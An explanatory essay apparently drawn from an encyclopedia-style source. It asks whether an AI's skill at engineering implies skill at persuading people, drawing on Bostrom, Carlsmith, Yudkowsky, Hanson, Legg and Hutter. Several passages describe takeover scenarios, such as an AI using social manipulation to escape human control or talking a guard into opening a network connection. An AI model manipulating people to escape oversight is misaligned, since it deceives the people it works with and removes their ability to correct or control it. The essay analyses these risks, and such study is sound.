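# Does skill at achieving goals in the physical world carry over to persuading people?

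## What it would mean for skill at reaching goals to carry over

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds every person at nearly all kinds of mental work. Many arguments about what such a system could do include the inference that, because it designs machines and solves technical problems better than anyone alive, it could also talk people into doing what it wants. This inference matters because a system without a body depends on people for much of what happens outside a computer, such as running a laboratory, signing a contract or leaving the system switched on.

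Persuasion means changing what people believe, want or do through communication. Writers on superintelligence often group deception, bribery and threats with persuasion, which makes their claim much broader.

### Social skill in arguments about superintelligence

In the sixth chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, social manipulation lets the system escape human control, win support and get others to take the course it prefers. The other five are intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind; strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition; hacking, for stealing money and computing hardware; technology research, for creating a military force;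 and economic productivity, for earning what it needs.

Among these uses, persuading a government is much harder than talking one guard into opening a network connection. Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so a system could out-argue every individual it met and still not qualify.

Bostrom expects that AI systems might have very different profiles of skill, so he does not assume that a technically skilled system would also be socially skilled. He also thinks a system good enough at AI research could build the social skills it lacked. He suspects that a system skilled only at engineering may be harder to build than it sounds, since it would have to understand what its users were asking for.

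Other arguments depend less on persuasion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), considers systems that outperform the best humans at "some set of tasks" that bring real power in today's world. His examples include engineering, scientific research, hacking, political strategy and persuasion. A system could qualify by excelling at several of these without being good at persuasion. If skill at engineering doesn't carry over to persuasion, that would therefore weaken Carlsmith's argument much less than it would weaken a scenario in which the system has to talk its way out of confinement.

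### What the word "intelligence" already includes

How safe it seems to infer skill at persuasion from skill at physical goals depends partly on what one means by intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected ten definitions by psychologists and looked for common features. They found an individual dealing with surroundings, a goal by which to judge success, and an emphasis on learning, which implies that the surroundings are partly unknown. They summarized intelligence as something that "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is any situation, task or problem, so a workshop and a conversation with a reluctant voter are both environments.

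This definition concerns results. Reasoning, planning and abstract thought can produce them, but Legg and Hutter decline to specify which of these a system must have. In *What is Intelligence?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of AI, calls the same idea "optimization power". *Optimization*, an earlier essay by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes a way to measure it in bits.

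Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares use a related definition in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is guessing what one will see or hear, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Persuasion involves both, because the speaker has to predict how the listener will take a remark and find one that gets the listener to believe or do what the speaker wants.

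In their account, a mind is more general when it can predict and steer across more domains, where a domain is a class of tasks that share rules, feedback and means of action. Skill in one domain proves little about skill in others. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the book's website, says that the stock market predicts short-term share prices, and the program Stockfish steers chessboards, better than any individual can. Neither could handle tasks in other domains, such as comforting a friend or selling a car.

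Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every sort of prediction and steering problem. They limit the definition to problems on which there is much room to beat people, because no mind could beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, but they think this limit applies only to very tiny games. If there is much room to beat people at persuasion, a superintelligence is by definition very good at it.

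*Isn't intelligence overrated?* also responds to readers who picture a clever machine as a bookish person with poor social skills. It argues that charisma comes from the brain, as engineering talent does, and that both are part of what separates humans from mice. This is a good reason to expect that some machine could have both abilities, but a weaker reason to expect that a machine with one will have the other. The passage also leaves open how nature has divided the two abilities between "the nerds and the pop stars".

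*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, an article in the magazine Reason, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their premise by defining intelligence to include steering, which merges understanding with acting. An economist can understand markets without directing them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction requires steering, because a physicist who wants to predict better has to design experiments, notice halfway through that the magnets are too weak, and change course. That seems right about physics, but it doesn't show that a researcher who is good at running experiments will also be good at persuading people. A definition can't settle whether the systems that engineers actually build will be good at both.

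### Three claims in one

The question is hard partly because "the skill carries over" can mean at least three things. Suppose an AI system designs gas turbines. It reads a customer's request in plain English, proposes a design, receives a score from a simulator and adjusts itself. After enough rounds, its turbines are better than any human team's.

**Shared method** is the claim that the same learning procedure works in both domains when developers train a system in each. Suppose the company trains a blank copy of the turbine system on conversations with voters, scoring each conversation by whether the voter's opinion changed, and the copy becomes as good as the best human canvassers. The procedure has then worked in both domains, but the original turbine system still can't argue for anything. Larger versions of the canvasser also do no better, because the first version already persuades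 the voters who are open to persuasion.

Games provide an example of a shared method. Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that a variant of the first successful algorithm for Go broke records in chess, and that the same algorithm also excelled at Atari video games. Although the same method worked across these games, skill at one did not carry over to another, so the system had to learn each game by practising it.

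**Carry-over** is the claim that skill learned in one domain appears in another without training there. Suppose the turbine designer has learned a lot about what people care about from years of vague requests, and is now good at winning over sceptical customers without having been trained to do so. That would be carry-over, but shared method could still be false, because training the system directly on persuasion might fail if reports of changed minds arrived too late and were too unreliable to learn from. A more powerful successor might also design far better turbines without winning over any more customers.

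**Returns to ability** are the gains a system makes in a domain for each increase in its general ability. Suppose the turbine designer cannot persuade anyone and its training procedure fails on conversations. The company buys a separate persuasion program, which psychologists wrote by hand, and connects it to the designer's general memory and reasoning. Each upgrade to that memory and reasoning lets the program take more account of each listener and so persuade more people. Returns to ability are steep, although neither the designer's practice on turbines nor its training procedure contributed anything.

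In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed describing a system by a production function, which gives its output on a particular task as a function of its inputs and features. Let output in domain d be f_d(a, x), where a is general ability and x is everything else the system has to work with, such as time, data, money and access to people. The slope ∂f_d/∂a is the return to ability in that domain. Turbine design and persuasion have different functions, and a steep slope in one implies nothing about the slope in the other. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure minds this way, partly because ideas and memories do not come in interchangeable units, so the formula is more useful for illustrating the idea than for measuring ability.

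Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to a slight expansion of mental faculties. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, replied that much larger increases in brain size and complexity came before humans and had no such effect. Carlsmith makes a similar point: chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. In this picture, both remarks suggest that the slope can stay nearly flat over a long stretch and then turn steep, so extrapolating in either direction is risky.

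Large effects on people can also come from volume. A system that writes to a million people and changes the minds of one in a hundred has persuaded ten thousand, possibly with arguments no better than a competent person's. Throughput, the amount of text a persuader can produce in a given time, therefore belongs among the other inputs x. Its effect can't be separated from that of ability just by counting the minds changed.

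A system skilled at engineering will therefore be skilled at persuasion only if the skill carries over, or if the same method can produce both skills and someone, possibly the system itself, does the extra training. In both cases, extra skill at persuasion must also improve results enough for being "better than any person" to matter much. Writers easily switch between these readings because "general" can describe learning or performance. *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry, uses the word for learning when it describes an artificial general intelligence as one that could learn a tremendous variety of domains, including some it knew nothing about when it was switched on. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between general and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them. Legg and Hutter meet the same difficulty when they ask whether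 a young child is as intelligent as an adult. They trace it to time scale, meaning whether the agent must succeed at once, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. Similarly, a system that designs turbines might already be good at persuasion, or it might become good only after ten years of practice.

### How people differ from turbines as a target

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contrasts a nuclear accident with an AI system that seeks power. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid cleanup. Carlsmith has in mind machines that resist people, but the contrast applies equally when people resist a machine that is trying to persuade them.

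Unlike a turbine blade, a listener has a stake in the outcome and will often ask what the speaker stands to gain. Listeners can walk away, or agree politely and then do nothing, which may look exactly like success to the speaker. People also learn from each other, so a sales trick that works in spring can be common knowledge by autumn, whereas cutting one piece of steel does not make other steel harder to cut. A doubtful listener can ask a friend, a lawyer or another AI system for advice, and someone with the opposite aim may be trying to persuade the same listener.

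A machine can reach a goal even when someone is working against it, as Stockfish does when it wins at chess. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result within hours, the opponent is not allowed to get help from others, and a program can practice by playing millions of games against itself. Persuasion has none of these features, and the lack of quick, clear feedback may matter most for a system that learns by trial and error.

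A turbine designer can run thousands of simulations overnight, but a researcher testing a message has to compare people who received it with a control group who did not, because opinions drift on their own and answers to the same question vary from day to day. The persuasive effect is the difference in average attitude or behaviour between the two groups, usually given in percentage points. Suppose about half of the public agrees with a proposal and a message raises that share by two points. With a thousand people in each group, chance alone produces differences of about two points in either direction, so the researcher can't reliably tell whether the message had an effect. Detecting the effect of this one message reliably takes roughly ten thousand people per group, and checking whether the change lasts a month requires measuring it again.

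Physical tasks and persuasion are not sharply distinct. Corrosion in a bridge may take decades to show, while a telephone sale succeeds or fails within minutes. Large engineering projects also involve convincing many people. Still, a system that learned physical tasks in a simulator learned them under conditions that are rare in persuasion.

### How developers train a language model

Much of the recent evidence on AI and persuasion comes from language models, programs that produce text, and how developers build them affects what an experiment can show. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the first stage. Developers turn text into numbers and give random starting values to a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The largest models had a few trillion weights by early 2025. A fixed series of calculations combines the text with the weights to give a probability for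 each possible next piece of text. At first the probabilities are nonsense. For each weight, the computer then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the correct next piece more probable, and it adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this over trillions of words.

The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. A model loses one bit if it gave the right continuation one chance in two, and three bits if it gave it one chance in eight. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* explains that a model scored on the probability itself would do best by claiming certainty about its most likely guess, while the logarithm rewards it for reporting its real estimate.

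The text that large language models are trained on includes engineering manuals, speeches, advertisements, novels and family quarrels. A model can better predict the next line of a quarrel if it has some grasp of what each person believes and wants, so every large language model has had a lot of indirect practice with social matters before anyone tries to make it useful. Experiments on these models therefore cannot test whether skill in one domain carries over to another that the model has never been exposed to, but they can test whether further training in one domain changes performance in the other.

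That further training comes in two main kinds. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, for instance by showing it examples of good answers, or by asking people which of two answers they prefer and adjusting the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. The model learns what people approve of, which is already a modest social skill. Developers then add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which many of them count as part of post-training. The model attempts a mathematics problem or coding task many times, a program checks each result, and the computer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

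The imagined turbine designer learned in this second way. If a language model becomes more persuasive after training on mathematics and code, that is evidence of carry-over, whereas a gain after training on listeners' reactions suggests a shared method. Training on listeners' reactions is hard to arrange because no program can verify that a person has changed their mind. Developers have to use something they can score quickly, such as human ratings or a simulated listener's responses. The model then learns to score well with those raters or that simulated listener, who may not resemble the person it will talk to.

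## Formal arguments for a general ability to reach goals

Practising mathematics may make a system better only at mathematics, or better at reaching goals of every kind. Several researchers have tried to define this general ability precisely enough to measure it. Under their definitions, a high general score would imply rather little about skill at persuasion.

### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky begins with a list of possible outcomes, ranked by how much the system prefers them. Optimisation power is how far up its own ranking the system can push the actual outcome. To put a number on it, count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system got, and compare that count with the whole list:

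optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

Reaching the top half of the list takes one bit, reaching the top quarter takes two, and each additional bit halves that fraction.

Suppose a lock has 1,024 possible codes and only one opens it. A system that finds the code has hit one outcome in 1,024, which is 10 bits. Now suppose a campaign has 1,024 possible messages, each of which would raise support for a proposal by 9 to 10 percentage points. Finding the best message is also 10 bits. But finding the code opens the lock, while finding the best message gains the campaign at most one point over the worst message. If the effects are spread evenly, it gains about half a point over a message picked at random.

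The two figures agree because the formula uses only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. Adding candidates raises the number of bits but not the largest possible effect. If the effects are scattered at random between 9 and 10 points, the best of a million messages scores about 20 bits, yet on average it beats the best of 1,024 by only about a thousandth of a point. The narrow range is an assumption, and only experiments on people can show how wide the real range is.

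A few bits can also matter a great deal. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it correctly takes one bit. A guard's choice to open a door or keep it shut is likewise a one-bit target.

Readers who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* found odder cases. An AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads exerts about one bit of optimization power, even if it vaporises the coin and then harnesses a star to power its search for signs of a trick. Another reader compared two tasks that each require producing ten million binary digits. Making all the digits the same is worth 9,999,999 bits because only two sequences qualify, yet it takes only a few lines of code. Making the digits play as a pleasant song is worth fewer bits because far more sequences qualify, but most programmers would find it much harder.

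Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once. A system that could only submit sequences and learn whether each one passed would find it harder than the song. That seems right, but it means difficulty depends on what a system already understands, which the number of bits doesn't measure. A system that understands metal but not people could find ten bits of turbine design easy and ten bits of persuasion hopeless.

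The baseline also matters. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, includes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Persuasion researchers use a control group for the same purpose. Even the worst of the 1,024 messages gains nine points compared with people who receive no message.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of optimization in one domain. "Efficient" means the system gets its results from limited resources. Natural selection works across many domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but Yudkowsky rates its intelligence at close to zero because it runs millions of real experiments to get its results. Bees and beavers don't meet the "cross-domain" condition because each builds only its own kind of structure,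 a hive or a dam, while a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure.

A system that works across domains can also choose which domain to compete in. Garry Kasparov lost at chess to IBM's Deep Blue, but, as Yudkowsky points out, he could have won easily if the rules had let him kick the computer off the table. Similarly, a system that is good at engineering but can't persuade a guard to open a door may find a way to open it without the guard, which would make the system more dangerous but not more persuasive.

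### One score for every environment

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition of intelligence into a formula that covers every domain at once. An agent, written π, interacts with an environment, written μ. At each step it acts, observes something and receives a reward. V is the total reward it can expect, and the rules cap this at 1. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter let each additional bit of complexity halve an environment's weight, because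 they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence.

An agent could fail completely at some particular task and still score almost as high as an agent without that weakness. For example, an environment of complexity 20 bits has a weight of 2^(−20), or 1 in 1,048,576, and the most an agent can earn there is 1. Total failure in that environment therefore lowers the agent's score by at most about a millionth of a point, on a scale that runs from 0 to just under 1.

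Persuasion covers a whole class of environments, with different listeners, topics and goals, and together they have more weight than any one of them. A thousand environments of 20 bits each have a combined weight of about a thousandth of a point. But environments that short are unlikely to contain realistic people. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments of complexity 100 or less determine almost the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about as much information as a dozen typed characters, which leaves little room to describe a person.

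Legg and Hutter infer from a very high score that the agent does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. That generality doesn't guarantee competence in any particular domain. They compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times in ten the learner takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. Almost every environment has some regularity that the learner can exploit, so it scores higher than Deep Blue, which only plays chess, even though it would lose to Deep Blue at chess.

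The theory supports the idea of a shared method. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent could do so. If a general agent can learn persuasion by interacting with people, a single procedure could in principle learn both persuasion and turbine design. However, no computer can run AIXI, and the proof does not limit how many conversations it would need to learn persuasion.

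The word "simplest" is also ambiguous, because the length of a program depends on the reference machine, meaning the computer or programming language it is written for. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the difference can be enormous if the choice of machine is unrestricted. For any policy a computer can carry out, Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives great weight to one particular environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again after the first departure from it. An AIXI built on this machine keeps to the policy unless the reward it can expect is already very low. If the same machine sets the weights for the intelligence score, the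 policy scores close to the maximum, even if it consists of doing nothing.

Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but they report that attempts to identify a natural one have failed. Someone could choose a machine on which descriptions of conversations are short, so that persuasion dominates the score, or a machine on which tasks involving turbines dominate it.

### What the no free lunch theorems rule out

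A well-known family of results seems to rule out general ability altogether. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider problems in which a function f gives a score to each of a finite number of options. An algorithm tries the options one at a time, without repeating any, and can use the scores it has seen to decide what to try next. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, Wolpert and Macready prove that

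Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where d is the list of scores after m tries and both sums run over every possible f. Averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm performs equally well, including one that chooses at random. If an algorithm beats random search on some problems, it must do worse than random search on the rest.

For example, if a campaign has ten messages and each either works or fails, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns of results. If the campaign tests nine messages and all nine work, only two patterns fit the evidence, one in which the tenth message works and one in which it fails. If every pattern was equally likely at the start, the tenth message still has a 50% chance of working, even if it differs from the ninth by a single comma.

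Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) explain in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that the no-free-lunch theorem holds exactly when every rearrangement of the same scores among the options is equally probable. Designing turbines and canvassing voters don't meet this condition, because similar options tend to have similar scores. A blade a millimetre longer performs much like the original, and a message with one comma fewer persuades about as well. Legg and Hutter reply to the objection that their formula gives more weight to simple environments, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

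Wolpert accepts that the real world is uneven. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes him as writing that a non-uniform distribution "is why some algorithms tend to perform better than others in the real world". But he asks for a formal justification for assuming any particular distribution.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, looked for the missing structure in real data. A list of random labels has no description much shorter than itself, but the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of many real datasets well below that length. They also gave networks designed for images tables of data from unrelated fields, including airline delays and people's clicks, by turning each column into a pixel. Although these tables have no spatial structure, the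 researchers proved that the networks would predict new cases well. Language models gave higher probability to simple number sequences even before any training, when their weights were still random.

The click data are the most relevant because they record what people do. The same kind of network that sorts photographs can learn something about human choices, which is evidence for a shared method. But the researchers trained on each table separately, so the experiment doesn't test whether skill on one carries over to another. Predicting a click is also much easier than changing someone's mind.

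Everitt and colleagues replaced the uniform distribution with one that favours simple problems, much as Legg and Hutter do. They proved that some algorithms then do better than others, but that under weak assumptions no algorithm a computer can run does much better than random search. They measured performance by the number of tries needed to find the best option, whereas an engineer or a campaigner would usually settle for a good one.

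Wolpert and Macready anticipated the appeal to structure. They argue that the existence of structure alone gives no reason to prefer one algorithm over another; someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes a related point about cross-validation, the common practice of trying several algorithms on held-back data and keeping the one that does best. Unless one assumes something about how the problems relate to the algorithms, keeping the one that does worst works equally well. Cross-validation is very useful in practice, but a developer who expects the method that worked best on turbines to work best at persuading voters is making an assumption of the same kind, and it needs evidence from voters.

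The theorems show that a general ability to reach goals has to come from a match between the learner and the structure of its problems. They don't rule out such an ability in a structured world, but a learner might be very well matched to problems involving turbines and still be poorly matched to persuading listeners.

### Speed of learning as the measure

The definitions so far are based on results, but the AI researcher Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. His definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. To test for this ability, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that require only knowledge close to what people are born with.

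ARC Prize, which uses the puzzles to track progress towards human-level AI, explains the reason for the definition. With unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can give a system as much skill as they want, and that skill is then little evidence of how well the system generalises. If two systems are equally good at winning over sceptical customers, but one learned from a hundred conversations and the other from ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

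Likewise, the turbine designer's superb turbines might come from quick learning or from billions of simulated trials, and we can't tell which from the turbines alone. If it learned quickly, there is some reason to expect that it would also learn persuasion from a modest number of conversations. If it needed billions of trials, it would probably also need a great many conversations, which take much longer to collect than simulations. Even a quick learner needs some practice, so Chollet's definition is more useful for predicting how much practice a system would need to learn persuasion than for judging whether it already has the skill.

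### From the savannah to the Moon

People often cite humans as evidence of general ability. Natural selection never favored our ancestors for understanding orbital mechanics, yet people with essentially the same brains landed on the Moon in 1969. Yudkowsky concludes that humans' domain was always broader than the savannah, something more like "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", that is, almost any orderly situation that isn't too intricate.

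The Moon landing is good evidence that one kind of brain can learn tasks very unlike those that shaped it. It is weaker evidence that skill carries over without training. The people who designed the rockets studied for years, used centuries of recorded physics and worked in a huge organisation. A hunter with the same brain and none of that schooling could not have done the work. Humans mainly use the same ability to learn across these domains, so the Moon landing fits a shared method better than carry-over.

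The Moon landing also shows that a social animal can learn engineering, whereas the inference about AI runs from engineering to social skill. Our ancestors lived in groups, where they had to win allies, settle quarrels and judge whether others were lying. Selection could therefore act on social skill directly, and engineering came later. The example doesn't show whether a system that began with engineering would be good with people. Comparisons of apes with young children bear on that question more directly.

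Human ability may be less general than it seems. Yudkowsky grants that humans are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. Legg and Hutter doubt that a human would score especially high on their formula, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. People also tend to judge generality by the tasks humans have managed to do, which makes human ability look broader than it would on a list of tasks chosen without humans in mind.

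### Acquiring the missing skill

Bostrom suggests that a system strong at AI research could build whatever social skill it lacked, which avoids most of these difficulties. It could design a training programme, or a second system, and learn to persuade the way human engineers learned rocketry. The system would then acquire persuasive skill rather than carry it over from engineering, which seems the more plausible route from technical skill to social skill. This depends on a learning method that also works for persuasion, and on feedback from people.

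The lock and the messages differ most in how easily a machine can tell which option works best. Trying one code per second, it can test all 1,024 codes in about 17 minutes, and the lock opens as soon as it enters the right one. To test messages, it has to compare groups of people. If reliably detecting a two-point difference in a yes-or-no answer takes about ten thousand people per group, detecting a one-point difference takes about forty thousand, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. One point is the gap between the best and worst of the 1,024 messages. If their effects are evenly spaced, telling the best from the runner-up would take about forty billion people per group, roughly five times the world's population.

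No sensible campaign would attempt this, since a difference of a thousandth of a point is too small to matter. A capable researcher would instead look for patterns, such as whether messages about cost do better than messages about fairness, so that each result also helps predict how untested messages would do. Research skill therefore reduces the number of people needed, perhaps by a great deal, but not to zero.

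Some of the feedback already exists in election results, sales records and old arguments, which show how people reacted in the past. A system can learn from these without speaking to anyone. It could also use them to build simulated listeners and practise on those very quickly. But a simulated listener may not resemble a real one, so the system would still have to try its best messages on real people or find records of someone else doing so. How much time and effort this takes in practice depends on how developers train AI systems.

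Learning to persuade people also takes time, and others may notice it happening. A system that is already persuasive can use the skill in its first conversation, but one that has to learn needs access to people while it is still unpersuasive, and perhaps permission from whoever controls that access. This is a serious obstacle for a confined system but a minor one for a system that already talks with the public every day.

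### Hanson's objection: many separate parts

These arguments depend on there being a general ability to measure or improve, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that there is one. In a series of blog posts in 2008, he and Yudkowsky mainly debated whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Much of their disagreement was about what ability consists of.

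Hanson thinks a capable mind consists mostly of a very large number of parts, such as facts, techniques and specialised tools, each of which someone has to discover or learn. "Intelligence" is then a summary of how many good parts a system has, much as "wealth" summarises a person's houses, shares and savings. People become rich by acquiring particular assets like these. Hanson accepts that IQ is a feature of human brains and that researchers can study how people's output varies with it. But he thinks it is hard to group diverse tasks sensibly even for humans, and he doesn't see how to extend the idea to arbitrary systems on a very wide range of tasks.

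Yudkowsky gives much more weight to the design of the mind as a whole. He thinks a few deep improvements in how a system learns and searches could raise its performance almost everywhere, because the system could then find facts and techniques for itself. The evidence on neural networks favours him on method. Goldblum and colleagues note that a single design, the transformer, has replaced many specialised programs for language, images and other data. But systems built with that design learn from vast quantities of text that people wrote about many different subjects, which is roughly what Hanson would expect if most ability lies in the parts.

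Hanson's picture allows carry-over, because two domains can share parts. Suppose turbine design and persuasion each draw on a hundred parts and have sixty in common, such as planning, arithmetic and understanding plain English. A system that has mastered turbine design then has sixty of the parts it needs for persuasion. If each part adds equally to the result, the system will be a fairly good persuader without further training. If the parts depend on one another, so that each missing part halves the effect, the forty missing parts reduce it to about a trillionth. Real skills probably lie between these extremes. A speaker who knows the facts and plans well, but can't tell when the listener has taken offence, might lose much more than a hundredth of the effect.

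## Arguments about how far greater intelligence can move people

Suppose a system has arbitrarily high general ability, whatever its source. The returns to ability in persuasion, which are the slope of the production function Hanson proposed, determine how much more it could get people to believe or do than a skilled human could. Most writing about these returns is argument rather than measurement.

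These arguments are easier to judge if we imagine raising a system's ability while holding fixed everything else it has to work with, including its money, its reputation and the number of people it can reach. A limit that remains is a limit on what ability can achieve, whereas one that disappears only once someone gives the system a bank account or a million users is a limit on resources or access.

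### Unpredictable societies and the dog's bone

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the gains from greater intelligence level off early in human affairs. They wrote when GPT-3 was a current language model, but their argument doesn't depend on how advanced the technology was. They grant that some future system will far outperform every human in many fields and may be able to pursue plans for years.

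Barak and Edelman then separate tasks by how soon anyone can judge the result. Others can test an engineer's bridge design before building it, but nobody can assess a company head's strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. The strategy depends on the behaviour of many people, who are hard to predict and react to one another. Barak and Edelman compare this to forecasting the weather. Sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin for a few days ahead, but their lead then shrinks, and beyond some point nobody can do better than a rule of thumb.

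In a chaotic system, a large gain in ability can extend a forecast only slightly. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then stays useful for about ten days, and measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten more. Nobody knows the doubling time for a political campaign, and Barak and Edelman claim only that societies resemble chaotic systems, not that they meet the formal definition.

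They conclude that an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They also think the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who have AI tools of their own. In their thought experiment, two firms compete, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the first firm to gain little advantage from having AI leadership, and they cite Swedish data in which chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than doctors.

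This argument is about ability, since it would hold even for a system with plenty of money and contacts. But it applies much more to long plans than to persuasion. A sales call lasts twenty minutes, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass current human performance in marketing. A persuader can also adjust during the conversation without predicting every response in advance. Barak and Edelman's division of jobs is not clear-cut either. One reader objected that many politicians look no further than the next election, while good science often needs a long plan, such as Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which succeeded only when Perelman completed it.

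They also argue that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has some chance p of reaching a dead end, a learner that acts more or less at random reaches the reward after H steps with probability (1 − p)^H. With p at 5%, that is about 60% for ten steps and 0.6% for a hundred, so the learner rarely sees a long plan succeed. A canvasser can't take back a remark and try another, as a chess program can with a move. This is a reason to doubt that the method behind the chess program would also produce a good long-term persuader, but it has no bearing on how much a system with that skill could achieve.

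Barak and Edelman spend only two sentences on social manipulation. They doubt that greater intelligence helps much with it because, they argue, it helps little when you try to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy.

An owner's failure to persuade a dog to give up a bone shows little about how far greater intelligence could move people, because a dog doesn't have the kind of mind that an argument works on. A rock would be even harder to persuade, for the same reason. A dog can't grasp that the bone may splinter and make it ill, whereas a speaker can use warnings, promises and calculations to persuade a person, who understands them. Owners who want a bone back, like parents who want a toy back from a child, also don't try very hard. Trainers get dogs to herd sheep after months of practice, and an advertising company puts far more analysis into winning a click than any parent puts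 into getting a toy back. A parent could probably get the toy at once by telling the child that a monster lives inside it, but most parents are too kind to do this.

People can follow arguments and dogs can't, so the difficulty of persuading a dog to give up a bone is poor evidence that people are hard to persuade. This difference doesn't show that people are easy to persuade, though, because someone who can follow an argument can also wonder why the speaker is making it. And the quickest way to get the bone is to offer the dog a sausage, which depends more on having something to trade than on intelligence.

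### Ten words or a year of conversation

A system may also have little information about its listener and few ways to act. A chess program far better than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces. Similarly, a brilliant system that can send a stranger only 500 words of text has very limited means of persuading them. The economist Bryan Caplan gave an extreme example in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He was confident that even the most incredible intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself.

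Having many ten-word messages to choose from doesn't help if even the best one doesn't work. Caplan is very probably right, but he chose an act that people resist more than almost any other and a message that takes a few seconds to read. The situation of a plant manager who discusses maintenance with an AI system every day for a year is very different.

Elsewhere in the interview, while discussing weapons, Caplan points out that production usually needs several inputs together. A car factory can't make up for having half the materials by using twice the workers. Persuasion may be similar. Suppose the effect f is limited by the scarcer of two inputs, the system's ability a and its contact with the listener x, so that f = min(a, x). If the system can say only ten words, x is tiny and more ability adds nothing. After a year of conversation, ability may be the scarcer input, and more of it would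 then increase the effect. So if greater ability didn't make a confined system more persuasive, that would be only weak evidence about a system that talks with the public all day.

People who disagree about "superpersuasion" often have different powers in mind. It helps to separate five levels.

| Level | What the system could get people to do | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Below human | Accept a well-supported explanation, but less than a friend or a decent salesperson could achieve | People know it is a machine and can close the laptop |
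| Ordinary human | About as much as a friend who wants a favour, or the best car salesman in town | It has no money, status or company to offer |
| Charismatic leader | Devote their lives to a cause they would not have chosen | Such leaders may owe most of their success to circumstances |
| Beyond any human | Follow such a leader in far greater numbers, because the appeal fits each person; or do things they would normally never do, for reasons nobody understands | The first needs access to a great many people; the second resembles hypnosis, which works mainly on the willing |
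| Complete control | Make any movement the body is capable of | The system would need to know the listener's brain in detail |

AI has already passed the second level in some settings. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) reports experiments in which AI was reliably more persuasive than expert humans.

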